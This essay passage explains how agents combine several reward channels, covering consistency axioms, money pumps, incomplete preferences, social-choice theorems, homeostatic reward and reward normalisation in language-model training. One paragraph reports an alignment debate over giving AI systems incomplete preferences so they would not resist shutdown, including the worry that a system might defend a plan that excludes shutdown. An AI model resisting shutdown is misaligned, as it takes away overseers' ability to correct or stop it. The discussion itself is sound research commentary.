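Going to the pool first and then twice to the meadow is worth 5.82. We could not rank the two plans by their vector values, (9.5, 3.24) and (8.55, 4), but we can rank them by their scalar values. The deer should drink first because that plan has the higher scalar value.

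Bowling and colleagues proved that a scalar Markov reward, with a suitable discount for each step, captures an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

The fifth axiom excludes some ordinary preferences. Suppose the deer would rather drink after an evening of grazing, and rather graze after an evening of drinking. Adding the same evening before two futures can then reverse the deer's preference between them, or create a preference where it had none. The axiom rules this out because multiplying a difference by a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink or remove it. A deer that discounts future food and future water at different rates also breaks the axiom, because no single γ(*t*) fits both rates.

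This problem can often be fixed. If the deer's observations include how thirsty it is, then drinking while thirsty and drinking while full are different steps and can have different rewards. Bowling and colleagues point out that including more in the agent's situation can make a single reward work for other goals in a similar way. A single number is still enough, but only because the description of each step now accounts for the changing exchange rate.

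They also give a procedure for constructing the reward. It sorts the possible steps by preference, finds the break-even gambles, and calculates the rewards and discounts from them. An engineer could follow it and build the result into a learning machine, which would then represent the scale.

### What an agent with separate rewards gives up

An agent that neither combines its rewards nor behaves as if it did must break at least one axiom. Which axiom it breaks depends on how it chooses. The majority rule breaks transitivity, and a lexical ordering breaks continuity.

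A constraint breaks independence. Suppose the deer wants as much food as possible provided that its expected water is at least 1 unit, and its options now include a stream bank at (2, 1). It prefers the bank to the meadow, because the meadow at (5, 0) has too little water. Now suppose the deer tosses a coin. Tails sends it to the near pool, and heads sends it to either the bank or the meadow, which it must choose before the toss. Choosing the bank gives it (1, 2.5) on average, and choosing the meadow gives it (2.5, 2). Both have enough water, so the deer now prefers the meadow for heads, which is a reversal that independence rules out.

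The example also shows why breaking independence can be awkward in practice. Before the toss, the deer plans to go to the meadow if the coin lands heads. After heads, the pool is no longer possible, the meadow breaks the constraint, and the deer wants to go to the bank instead. Bowling and colleagues regard this reversal as harder to defend than violating independence alone, since the deer's plan for heads depended on the possibility of tails, which didn't happen. One could reply that the constraint was always about the average over many evenings, which is reasonable if the agent does face many evenings, but it then has to stick to its plan after the coin lands.

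An agent that compares its options only by dominance gives up completeness, the axiom with the fewest defenders. Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality does not require preferences to be complete or even transitive. He asks only that no cycle of preferences include a strict preference, a condition he takes from the economist Kotaro Suzumura.

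### The money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can end up paying for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic cares about rank and pay, and chooses by rank when two salaries are $500 apart and by pay when they are $1,000 apart. So the academic prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

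The academic pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap the full professorship for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to return to the full professorship. The academic then has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

The obvious way to avoid the loss is to look ahead. Suppose only the last swap costs money and the academic knows all three offers in advance. At the last offer, the academic would pay to swap the associate post for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to the full professorship minus $20, which is worse than keeping the assistant post. So the academic accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and loses nothing.

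Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that looking ahead no longer helps. The dean first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean offers the associate post in exchange for the full one, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. Neither of these swaps costs anything, and accepting any offer ends the negotiation. Work backwards again:

- At the last offer, the academic would take the assistant post over the full one.
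- At the second offer, the real choice is therefore between associate and assistant, and the academic would take associate.
- At the first offer, the real choice is between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20, and the academic prefers the full professorship even at that price.

So the academic pays $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. This version is persuasive because the circular preferences themselves cause the loss, not ignorance or short-sightedness. Gustafsson argues that preferences with this flaw are irrational even if it is never exposed, and doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. The likelihood of such a situation matters more for an animal. A deer with circular preferences among sites that it never visits in sequence would lose little or nothing because of them.

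### Preferences with gaps

An agent can avoid circular preferences and still have no single scale of value. Suppose an agent has two reward channels, food and water, and never combines them. It accepts any swap unless the new option is worse on one channel and no better on the other. It starts with A = (3, 1) and can obtain B = (1, 3) and A− = (2, 1).

The agent may swap A for B and then B for A−, because neither option in each swap dominates the other. It has now lost a unit of food and gained nothing, although it would never have swapped A for A− directly.

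This agent has a *preferential gap* between A and B, rather than being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, it would prefer B to A−, because A− is worse than A. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains an eleventh. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with an extra dollar. No utility function can represent a gap by giving both options the same number, because A and A− would then both equal B, and A could not be better than A−.

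The loss is also easier to avoid than the academic's. The agent doesn't have to make either swap, and Thornley proposes a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it remembers A, so it keeps B when offered A−, which is worse than A. An agent that got B without turning down A could still accept A−.

Thornley argues that this policy never forces an agent to act against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent has passed up A and now faces B and C. The policy would go against the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left only C, which the agent likes even less. But then B and C are both worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would not have given up A to reach them.

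The policy has drawbacks. A scalar agent never accepts a lower number than the one it has, so no series of swaps can leave it below its starting point, and it needs no memory of past offers. The agent with gaps must remember the options it passed up, or at least those that no other passed-up option dominates. It also needs foresight. If it swaps A for B and then a flood unexpectedly closes B, leaving only A− and (1, 1), the policy forbids both and the agent needs an exception. Its choice between B and A− also depends on what it passed up earlier, so an observer who sees only the current options can't predict it.

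Gustafsson objects to the last of these. Once A is gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and only the options that remain should matter. With that assumption, he builds a money pump that an agent with gaps is rationally bound to enter. Put into the same units, it offers an agent that holds A = (3, 1) four swaps in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. (2, 1)
2. (1.5, 1)
3. (1, 3)
4. (1, 2)

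At the final offer, the agent might take (1, 2) or keep A. At the third, it should therefore take (1, 3), because refusing could leave it with (1, 2), which is worse, or A, which it doesn't prefer. At the second, it might take (1.5, 1) or wait for (1, 3), since neither dominates the other. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to either (1.5, 1), which is worse than (2, 1), or (1, 3), which the agent doesn't prefer to (2, 1). So it takes (2, 1), although it could have kept A, which is (3, 1), by refusing every offer.

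An agent with Thornley's policy avoids the loss. Having refused (2, 1), it will not accept (1.5, 1), and having refused (1, 3), it will not accept (1, 2). Refusing the first offer can then lead only to (1, 3) or to A itself, so the agent risks nothing by refusing. The dispute is about whether past options may influence present choices. Gustafsson's assumption is a plausible principle of rationality, but an agent with gaps loses a unit of food by following it, while an agent that ignores it loses nothing in these examples. This makes the principle a weak basis for arguing that separate rewards lead to losses.

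Thornley draws a wider conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only connects axioms to a utility function, so anyone who wants to show that an agent without a utility function will suffer losses has to argue separately for each axiom. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and he concedes that his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump. If the case for completeness fails, much of the case for the other axioms loses its support, although the argument against circular preferences remains.

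### Several utility functions instead of one

Numbers can still describe an agent's preferences without completeness. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single utility function can respect every preference such an agent has, though it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave a more exact description in 2004. Assuming transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, they proved that there is a set of utility functions such that the agent likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected value as the second.

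For the agent that compares options only by dominance, the set can contain just two functions, the amount of food and the amount of water. Other agents fall between this one and the agent with a single scale. Suppose an agent is sure that a unit of food is worth at least half a unit of water and at most one and a half. Its set then contains a weighted sum for every exchange rate in that range. It still can't rank A = (3, 1) against B = (1, 3), because A scores higher only if a unit of food is worth more than a unit of water. But B now scores higher than A− = (2, 1) at every rate in the range, so the agent would refuse to swap B for A− without having to remember A. It could still take a smaller loss by going from A to B and then to (2.9, 1). As the range narrows, the agent can rank more pairs of options, and when only one rate is left it has a common currency. An agent can therefore have a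 rough sense of its rewards' relative worth without a single measure of value.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pictured such a set as a committee. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) starts with an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom. The agent behaves like a committee of two, one wanting pepperoni and the other mushroom, who must both agree to any change. Wentworth argued that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't run in circles, and that a finite number of options requires only a finite number of members. Like the single utility function, the committee describes how the agent behaves and need not exist inside it.

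Wentworth's committee also follows a different rule from the agent that lost its food. It accepts a swap only if no member loses by it, so it refuses to trade A for B and never reaches A−. It doesn't need to remember earlier options, because it compares each offer with the option it holds. But this rule can also block improvements. Suppose the committee starts at A− and can reach A only through B. Moving from A− to B loses food, so the committee stays at A−, even though A is better and no worse for any member.

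### Whether gaps last

This missed gain is the basis of an argument that Wentworth later made against his own view. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him in conversation that the members of a committee would do better to make a deal, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* records the exchange. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, develop the argument with two people who share a pizza. Their utilities are:

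| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David are offered new toppings at random a few times, and each can veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Each could promise to give up that veto. David gains 2 and John loses 1 from the first change, while John gains 2 and David loses 1 from the second. If the two changes happen equally often, both people gain overall.

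When one change would happen more often than the other, randomizing can balance them. Suppose that in 100 evenings John's veto would matter 20 times and David's 40 times. If John always gives way and David gives way half the time, each change happens 20 times. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, there are 20 fewer mushroom pizzas and 20 more pepperoni, and John and David each gain 20 units in total. After the deal, their joint preferences leave fewer pairs of options unranked. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either of them with a third, so only an agent described by a single utility function has no reason to change.

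The argument has acknowledged weaknesses. David and John think about the future when they sign the deal but ignore it when they decide on each pizza. If they expected different offers, they might find no odds that both would accept. A pizza's value can also change with the time left to trade it. A more basic limit is that the argument applies only to an agent that blocks every change one of its channels dislikes. An agent could instead keep its rewards separate and plan ahead.

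Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. The agent compares whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and follows any of the rest. It also never switches to something worse than a plan it could have had earlier. Petersen proved that an agent with this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. An agent at A− would see that it could reach A, which it prefers to A−, by going through B. It would therefore leave A−, and could then either stop at B or go on to A.

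Petersen and Wentworth disagreed about whether an agent with incomplete preferences ends up with a single scale anyway. Petersen considers a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but only because it has already made an arbitrary choice. Wentworth replied that this choice just completes the mule's preferences at the start, since from then on it acts as though they were complete. The question mattered to both of them because Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist shutdown. Wentworth feared that a system that had settled on a plan without a shutdown would defend that plan.

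Both descriptions fit a single walk, but repeated trials with a slightly better bale could distinguish them. A mule that valued hay and water on one scale and was exactly indifferent between them would choose the hay every time once the bale had an extra mouthful, but a mule with a gap in its preferences would still sometimes go to the water.

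## Setting exchange rates between rewards

A deer can satisfy every consistency axiom and still value food far too highly. The axioms allow almost any exchange rate between food and water, as long as the deer keeps to it. Something else has to determine the rate, and the numbers on the reward channels can't do this by themselves.

With weights of 0.4 on food and 0.6 on water, the near pool beat the meadow by 2.4 to 2.0. Suppose an engineer builds a robot deer with these weights, then starts recording food in units one-tenth as large. The meadow's food score rises from 5 to 50 and its total from 2.0 to 20, so the robot grazes instead of drinking. The change of units has changed the robot's choice, even though the grass is no more useful to it than before.

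A reward scale's zero point is as arbitrary as its unit, as it was for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. In a weighted sum, moving the zero usually doesn't affect a single choice, because it adds the same amount to every option, but it can when plans differ in length. Without discounting, two evenings worth 2.4 each total 4.8, while three evenings worth 1.5 each total 4.5, so the shorter plan is better. If we add 1 to the reward for every evening, the totals become 6.8 and 7.5, and the longer plan is better.

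### When each channel only ranks the options

Some channels may not supply a unit at all. Suppose the deer knows only how three sites rank on each channel, from best to worst:

- food: A, B, C
- water: B, C, A
- safety: C, A, B

Majority rule ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the same kind of circle as the one among the marsh, the wood and the hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the problem to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it for voters in 1785.

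The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. His theorem also applies to a single chooser if we treat each channel as a voter. With at least two channels and three options, no rule can turn every possible set of channel rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If every channel ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
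- The overall order of two options depends only on how the channels order those two.
- No single channel settles every comparison regardless of the others.

A lexical ordering meets all of them except the last, because the first channel alone determines the ranking of any two options it scores differently, as a dictator's vote would in an election.

Adding up the ranks breaks the second condition. Walasek and Brown, in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give an example with three apartments ranked on seven criteria, including rent, size and lighting. The ranks add up to 13 for the first apartment, 14 for the second and 15 for the third. The lowest total is best, so the first apartment wins. If someone else rents the second apartment, the first apartment's total becomes 11 and the third's becomes 10, so the third wins even though neither apartment has changed.

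Walasek and Brown think people are often in this position. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates for a professorship. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure based on how often other researchers cite someone's papers) and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The committee can compare the candidates' h-indices or their teaching ratings. But research and teaching are different covering values, and Walasek and Brown hold that there is no higher scale on which 22 points of h-index could outweigh 3 points of teaching. With only these two candidates to consider, the committee has to pick one covering value and decide by that.

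Trade-offs remain possible between attributes that serve the same covering value. Extraversion and conscientiousness may both make someone a better teacher, so a large advantage in one could make up for a small disadvantage in the other. When each attribute serves a different covering value, measuring it precisely is wasted effort because the extra precision can't be used in any trade-off, and a chooser might as well store only ranks. Arrow's theorem then applies, and Walasek and Brown conclude that some inconsistency in people's choices is unavoidable.

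The hiring example is less convincing if the second candidate has an h-index of 61 instead of 40. Most committees would presumably hire her at once, giving up one point of research for three points of teaching, while a committee that decided on research alone would choose the first candidate. This suggests that committees have at least a rough exchange rate. It could be a range of rates that settles this case but leaves the original one undecided.

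Walasek and Brown discuss a similar objection from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. In his example, a pregnant patient has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises the probability of a miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which Baron takes as evidence that she can weigh the two risks against each other. Walasek and Brown reply that she could reach the same decision by a rule that involves no trade-off. They are right about the single case, since she might ignore very small risks. But a rule of ignoring very small risks needs a cutoff, and a sensible cutoff would depend on what she stands to gain. Ignoring small differences can also produce circular preferences, as it did for the academic who disregarded small gaps in salary and fell victim to a money pump.

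Walasek and Brown's evidence from behaviour is also open to more than one reading. They cite an experiment by Vlaev and colleagues in which the amount people paid to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had, and argue that people with a common scale could easily trade money against pain consistently. However, people with a common scale would also pay more when they had more money if each extra pound mattered less to them, though perhaps the effect would not be as strong.

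One of the two main ways to escape Arrow's result works only if the rankings follow a certain pattern. Suppose the sites lie along a line, such as distance from a river, and each channel's ranking peaks at one distance and falls steadily on either side. With three channels, majority rule then never produces a circle. Among any three sites, the middle one is never the worst on any channel, whereas in the circle above each site is worst on one.

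The other way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use more information than rankings contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen drew this lesson from the theorem. But Sen also proved that giving each voter an interval scale is not enough unless something relates the units of the different scales. For the deer, the missing information is the exchange rate between its rewards.

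### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi approached the problem from the other end. He took an agent's overall preferences as given and worked out what form they must have. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem with two premises. The preferences on each channel, and the overall preferences, must all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. And whenever every channel is indifferent between two gambles, the agent must be indifferent too. The overall value *V* is then a weighted sum of the channel values, plus a constant:

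V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

In outline, the overall value of a gamble can depend only on its values on the separate channels, by the second premise. The first premise puts the value of a fair coin toss halfway between the values of its two results, both overall and on each channel, and other odds work in the same way. The overall value must therefore be a weighted sum of the channel values plus a constant, because no other kind of function preserves all such mixtures.

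The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so 0.4 and 0.6 satisfy it as well as 0.6 and 0.4. The premises also don't require a weight to be positive. Pitis accepts this deliberately, because the agent may be combining several people's preferences, and one of them may be a sociopath whose wishes should count against an option. Harsanyi's result doesn't contradict Arrow's or Sen's, because it starts from overall preferences that already contain the agent's exchange rates, while Arrow and Sen wanted a rule that could construct overall preferences from the channels alone.

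The second premise is also stronger than it looks. Offer the deer two coin tosses, with results written as (food, water):

- heads (4, 4), tails (0, 0)
- heads (4, 0), tails (0, 4)

For food, both tosses give an even chance of 4 units or nothing, and the same is true for water. Each channel is therefore indifferent, and any weighted sum gives the two tosses the same score. But a deer that needs both food and water to survive the night should take the first toss, and a deer that can survive on either should take the second. Neither preference is unreasonable. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports a weighted sum only where the value of food doesn't depend on how much water comes with it. (Pitis's own main result concerns a separate difficulty, channels that discount the future at different rates.)

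### Where the weights can come from

In animals, natural selection could have set the exchange rates. Ancestors that risked too much for food left fewer descendants, so the surviving rates should suit the conditions in which they evolved. This assumes conditions haven't changed much and that ancestors faced the trade-off often enough for selection to act on it. Walasek and Brown find it plausible that evolution gave people a liking for symmetrical faces and for high-calorie drinks, but not the ability to trade one against the other.

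An animal also has to apply its exchange rates to what it can sense, so it can choose wrongly even if its rate between energy and water is correct. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, suggest that animals are drawn to saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will benefit them.

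A designer usually sets the weights on a machine's rewards. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, gives the example of a researcher who trains a self-driving car to arrive quickly and obey traffic laws by assigning rewards and penalties to its behaviour. She has to decide how many minutes saved are worth one violation, and she may have no clear view until she sees how the car drives.

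Designers therefore often try several weightings and keep the one with the best results. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which describes a method for making reasoning models safer, does this with rewards for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. Equal weights gave the best scores on two safety benchmarks, while ratios such as 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 made training unstable. This is a sensible way to choose weights, but which weights look best depends on what the benchmarks measure. Both of these measured safety, so they could hardly show whether usefulness had enough weight.

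If an agent already makes choices, an observer can work out its exchange rate between two rewards by finding the amounts at which it is indifferent between them. Conover and Shizgal, for example, found that a rat was about equally attracted to sugar and to 43 pulses of stimulation. If a deer is indifferent between 2 units of water and 3 of food, and values each in proportion to its amount, a unit of food is worth two thirds of a unit of water. The calculation depends on that proportionality and on the animal's state staying the same during the measurements, which is hard to arrange with food and drink. Nor can an observer tell from indifference points whether the rate is a good one, since even a deer that is dying of thirst because it overvalues grass has them.

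One way to equalise the channels, seemingly without any judgement, is to rescale each one so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add the results. This removes the arbitrary unit and zero, but it makes the exchange rate depend on which options are available. If the deer can reach only the meadow and the near pool, each is best on one channel and worst on the other, so they tie at 1 however rich the meadow is.

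Adding an option can reverse a preference between two others. Suppose the deer can reach a bare ridge at (0, 0), a glade at (4, 2) and a fen at (2, 5). The glade scores 4/4 + 2/5 = 1.4 and the fen scores 2/4 + 5/5 = 1.5, so the deer goes to the fen. Now add a lake at (0, 10). The best score for water doubles, so the glade scores 1.2 and the fen and the lake score 1.0 each. The deer now goes to the glade instead of the fen, although neither place has changed. The apartments produced the same reversal.

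Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, has similar effects. Both methods assume that a typical difference on one channel matters as much as a typical difference on another. If all the sites within reach are almost equally safe, they make a trivial difference in danger count as much as the difference between a large meal and none.

### Exchange rates that move with need

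An animal's needs keep changing, so no fixed exchange rate between rewards suits it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the rate depends on the state of the body. Each physiological variable, such as blood sugar or hydration, has an ideal level called its *setpoint*. *Drive* is the body's overall distance from its setpoints, and the reward for an outcome is how much the outcome reduces drive.

In a simple version, drive is the sum of the squared deficits. A deer that lacks 4 units of food and 1 unit of water has a drive of 4² + 1² = 17. A unit of food lowers this to 3² + 1² = 10, and a unit of water lowers it to 4² + 0² = 16. The food is therefore worth 7 and the water 1. If the deer keeps eating, the next two units of food are worth 5 and 3. The deficits are then equal, and so are the rewards for reducing them. The model also limits appetite. If the deer had started by drinking all 4 units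 at the near pool, it would have overshot its water setpoint by 3 and raised its drive from 17 to 25, which counts as a punishment.

The general formula raises each deficit to a power *n*, adds the results, and takes the *m*-th root of the total. The sum of squares is the case where *n* is 2 and *m* is 1. Hunger then has no effect on the value of water, because the first unit of water reduces drive by 1 whether the deer is starving or full. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1, because one need can then suppress another. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a unit of food is still worth about 7 to the starving deer, but a unit of water is worth only 0.03, compared with 1 if the deer were not hungry. As evidence that real needs interact in this way, they cite findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite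 for phosphorus.

Their formula also makes the simulated animal avoid risk. Each further unit of food is worth less than the one before, so a steady supply is better than an unpredictable one with the same average. If the animal discounts future rewards, the policy that earns the most total reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its setpoints over time. This does not hold without discounting, because the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an animal that nearly starved on the way to the same end state would score as well as one that stayed comfortable.

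Juechems and Summerfield extend the model to goals such as financial security and social status. They describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with two lions and six elephants gained from another lion but not from another elephant. Participants gave about equal weight to the size of each offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. People can evidently use an exchange rate that changes with their holdings, though here the experimenters had set the rule that made it change.

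Juechems and Summerfield accept that need doesn't explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and people buy shoes on impulse.

The model's rewards also depend on the choice of units. Suppose we measure water in tenths of a unit, so that the deer lacks 10 instead of 1. Its drive is now 4² + 10² = 116, and the same drink removes 100 instead of 1. The drink is now more rewarding than the food, which still removes 7. Squaring makes the problem worse, because a tenfold change in the unit changes the reward a hundredfold. Serving only the greatest need would not help, because comparing a shortage of food with a shortage of water also requires comparable units.

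Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution tuned the setpoints and the two exponents. They also say drive can be interpreted as a measure of how improbable the animal's present state is. If the variables are independent and follow bell-shaped curves, this amounts to dividing each squared deficit by twice the variance of that variable. The unit then cancels out, as it does when we equalise channels by their spread. This method has a similar weakness, because an unusual state of the body need not be dangerous.

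### Combining rewards in language-model training

Developers of language models face the exchange-rate problem whenever they train a model on several rewards. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

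The usual practice with several rewards is to add them together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format, weighted equally. For a later model, the developers added a reward for keeping to one language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning. This reward slightly reduced performance. They accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable, but didn't state how much performance they would give up for a given gain in readability.

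When developers add rewards together before computing the advantage, the reward that varies most can dominate training. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated the correlation between each reward and the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training.

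They saw the practical effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model answered in easy English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes the same effect when developers use several separately trained reward models to steer a model as it writes. The reward model with the highest variance dominates whatever its weight, so the weight no longer has a clear meaning.

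Ichihara and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately and then add the results. Multiplying a reward by ten has no effect, because its standard deviation also grows tenfold. In the translation experiment, the Llama model improved slightly on both rewards, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 69% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the figure was 36%.

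Separate normalisation also changes the exchange rate. Take four answers that earn 1 or 0 for format and for correctness, with equal weights:

| Answer | Format | Correctness | Advantage if we add first | Advantage if we normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

If we add the rewards first, a correct answer in the wrong format (B) does as well as a wrong answer in the right format (A). If we normalise each reward first, training discourages B more than A. Three of the four answers had the right format and only two were correct, so format varied less than correctness, and normalising gave each difference in format more weight. If 15 of 16 answers had the right format and half were correct, a difference in format would count about twice as much as a difference in correctness.

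*BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that adding rewards before normalising them discards all information about how each reward contributed to the total, while normalising them first keeps some of it. The paper treats this information as useful for training, and it may be. But if the designer's weights express what she wants, two answers with the same total are equally good, and treating them differently departs from her exchange rate.

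*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supports separate normalisation for a different reason. Suppose there are two rewards and the model writes two answers, one of which earns neither. Under ordinary GRPO, the other answer has the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the spread removes the difference. Normalising each reward separately makes that answer's advantage twice as large when it earns both rewards as when it earns one.

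Separate normalisation usually improved results in their experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to solve mathematics problems in short answers scored 29.4% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 23.1% under ordinary GRPO. It exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of its answers, compared with 10.8% under GRPO. Before this training, the model scored 29.8% but exceeded the limit 91.5% of the time, so separate normalisation shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

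Dividing by the standard deviation causes problems when a reward hardly varies. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives a lower bound on the noise in each training update, and other things being equal, this bound doubles when the variance of the reward halves. Normalisation can also cancel a weight that the designer chose. If an added reward is the only thing that varies within a group, its weight multiplies both the differences from the group mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels out. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) varied the weight on an added prediction reward over a tenfold range. The size of the resulting advantages showed no trend, and training collapsed at every setting.

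The scores may also lack a meaningful unit. In *SAW* (2026), a grader of summaries is instructed to give 9 or 10 only to a summary without any filler, and 3 or 4 to one that is 30% filler. These instructions don't make the step from 4 to 5 equal to the step from 8 to 9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that keeps only the ranking of such scores within each group. This is reasonable for reward models, which usually learn from judgements about which of two answers is better. But adding ranks from several rewards would bring back the reversals that affected the apartments.

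*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the designer's exchange rate. It adds the weighted rewards as usual, but divides the total by a number based on how strongly the rewards correlate instead of how widely they vary. Every answer in a group has the same divisor, so the divisor changes how strongly the group affects training but not which answer does better.

They tested the method on programming, with seven rewards and weights that ranged from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.60 for passing every test. Their largest model solved 24.1% of a set of programming problems when trained with it, compared with 15.8% under ordinary GRPO and 16.2% when they normalised each reward separately. Across four benchmarks, the method's average lead over ordinary GRPO was 4.2 percentage points for the largest model and between 0.8 and 2.3 for the smaller ones. All the models came from one family, but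 the results suggest that training can improve without equalising the rewards.

Even a weight that normalisation preserves may have little influence on what a model learns. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones, and reduced the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Models learn to give short answers much more easily than correct ones. A weight sets how much a gain counts, not how hard it is to achieve, so a model may pursue an easy reward even when its weight is low.

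Changing the reward worked better. Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight on brevity now steadily increased the share of long answers, as the designer would expect. Under the new reward, the value of a short answer depends on whether it is correct, much as the value of water to a deer depends on whether the deer will starve before morning. A weighted sum of the two original rewards could not have expressed this dependence.

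## Goals that no fixed weighting can express

Suppose a deer can get through the night on a little food and a little water, but not without either. It can reach three places, scored as (food, water):

- meadow: (1, 0)
- pool: (0, 1)
- clearing: (0.4, 0.4)

The deer should go to the clearing, but no weighted sum of food and water ranks the clearing first. With a weight of *w* on food and 1 − *w* on water, the meadow scores *w*, the pool scores 1 − *w* and the clearing scores 0.4. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so the clearing always loses to the meadow or the pool, although neither dominates it. This happens because any fixed weighting lets plenty of food make up for having no water.

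A deer that scores each place by its worst channel chooses the clearing, which scores 0.4, over the meadow and the pool, which both score 0. The minimum of two numbers is still a single number, so the example rules out weighted sums but not all scalar measures of value.

### Averages, outcomes and steps

Now suppose the deer tosses a coin to choose between the meadow and the pool. On average it gets (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the clearing on both channels. If the deer takes the minimum of these averages, the toss scores 0.5 and ranks above the clearing. But every toss leaves the deer with either no food or no water. If the deer instead takes the minimum of each outcome and then averages, the toss scores 0 and ranks below the clearing.

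*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet scores zero on every run. The survey recommends judging policies by their averages when the same user runs a policy many times and the rewards accumulate. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the opposite case with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and so cares about the result of that treatment, not the average. The deer's situation is similar if one night without water would kill it.

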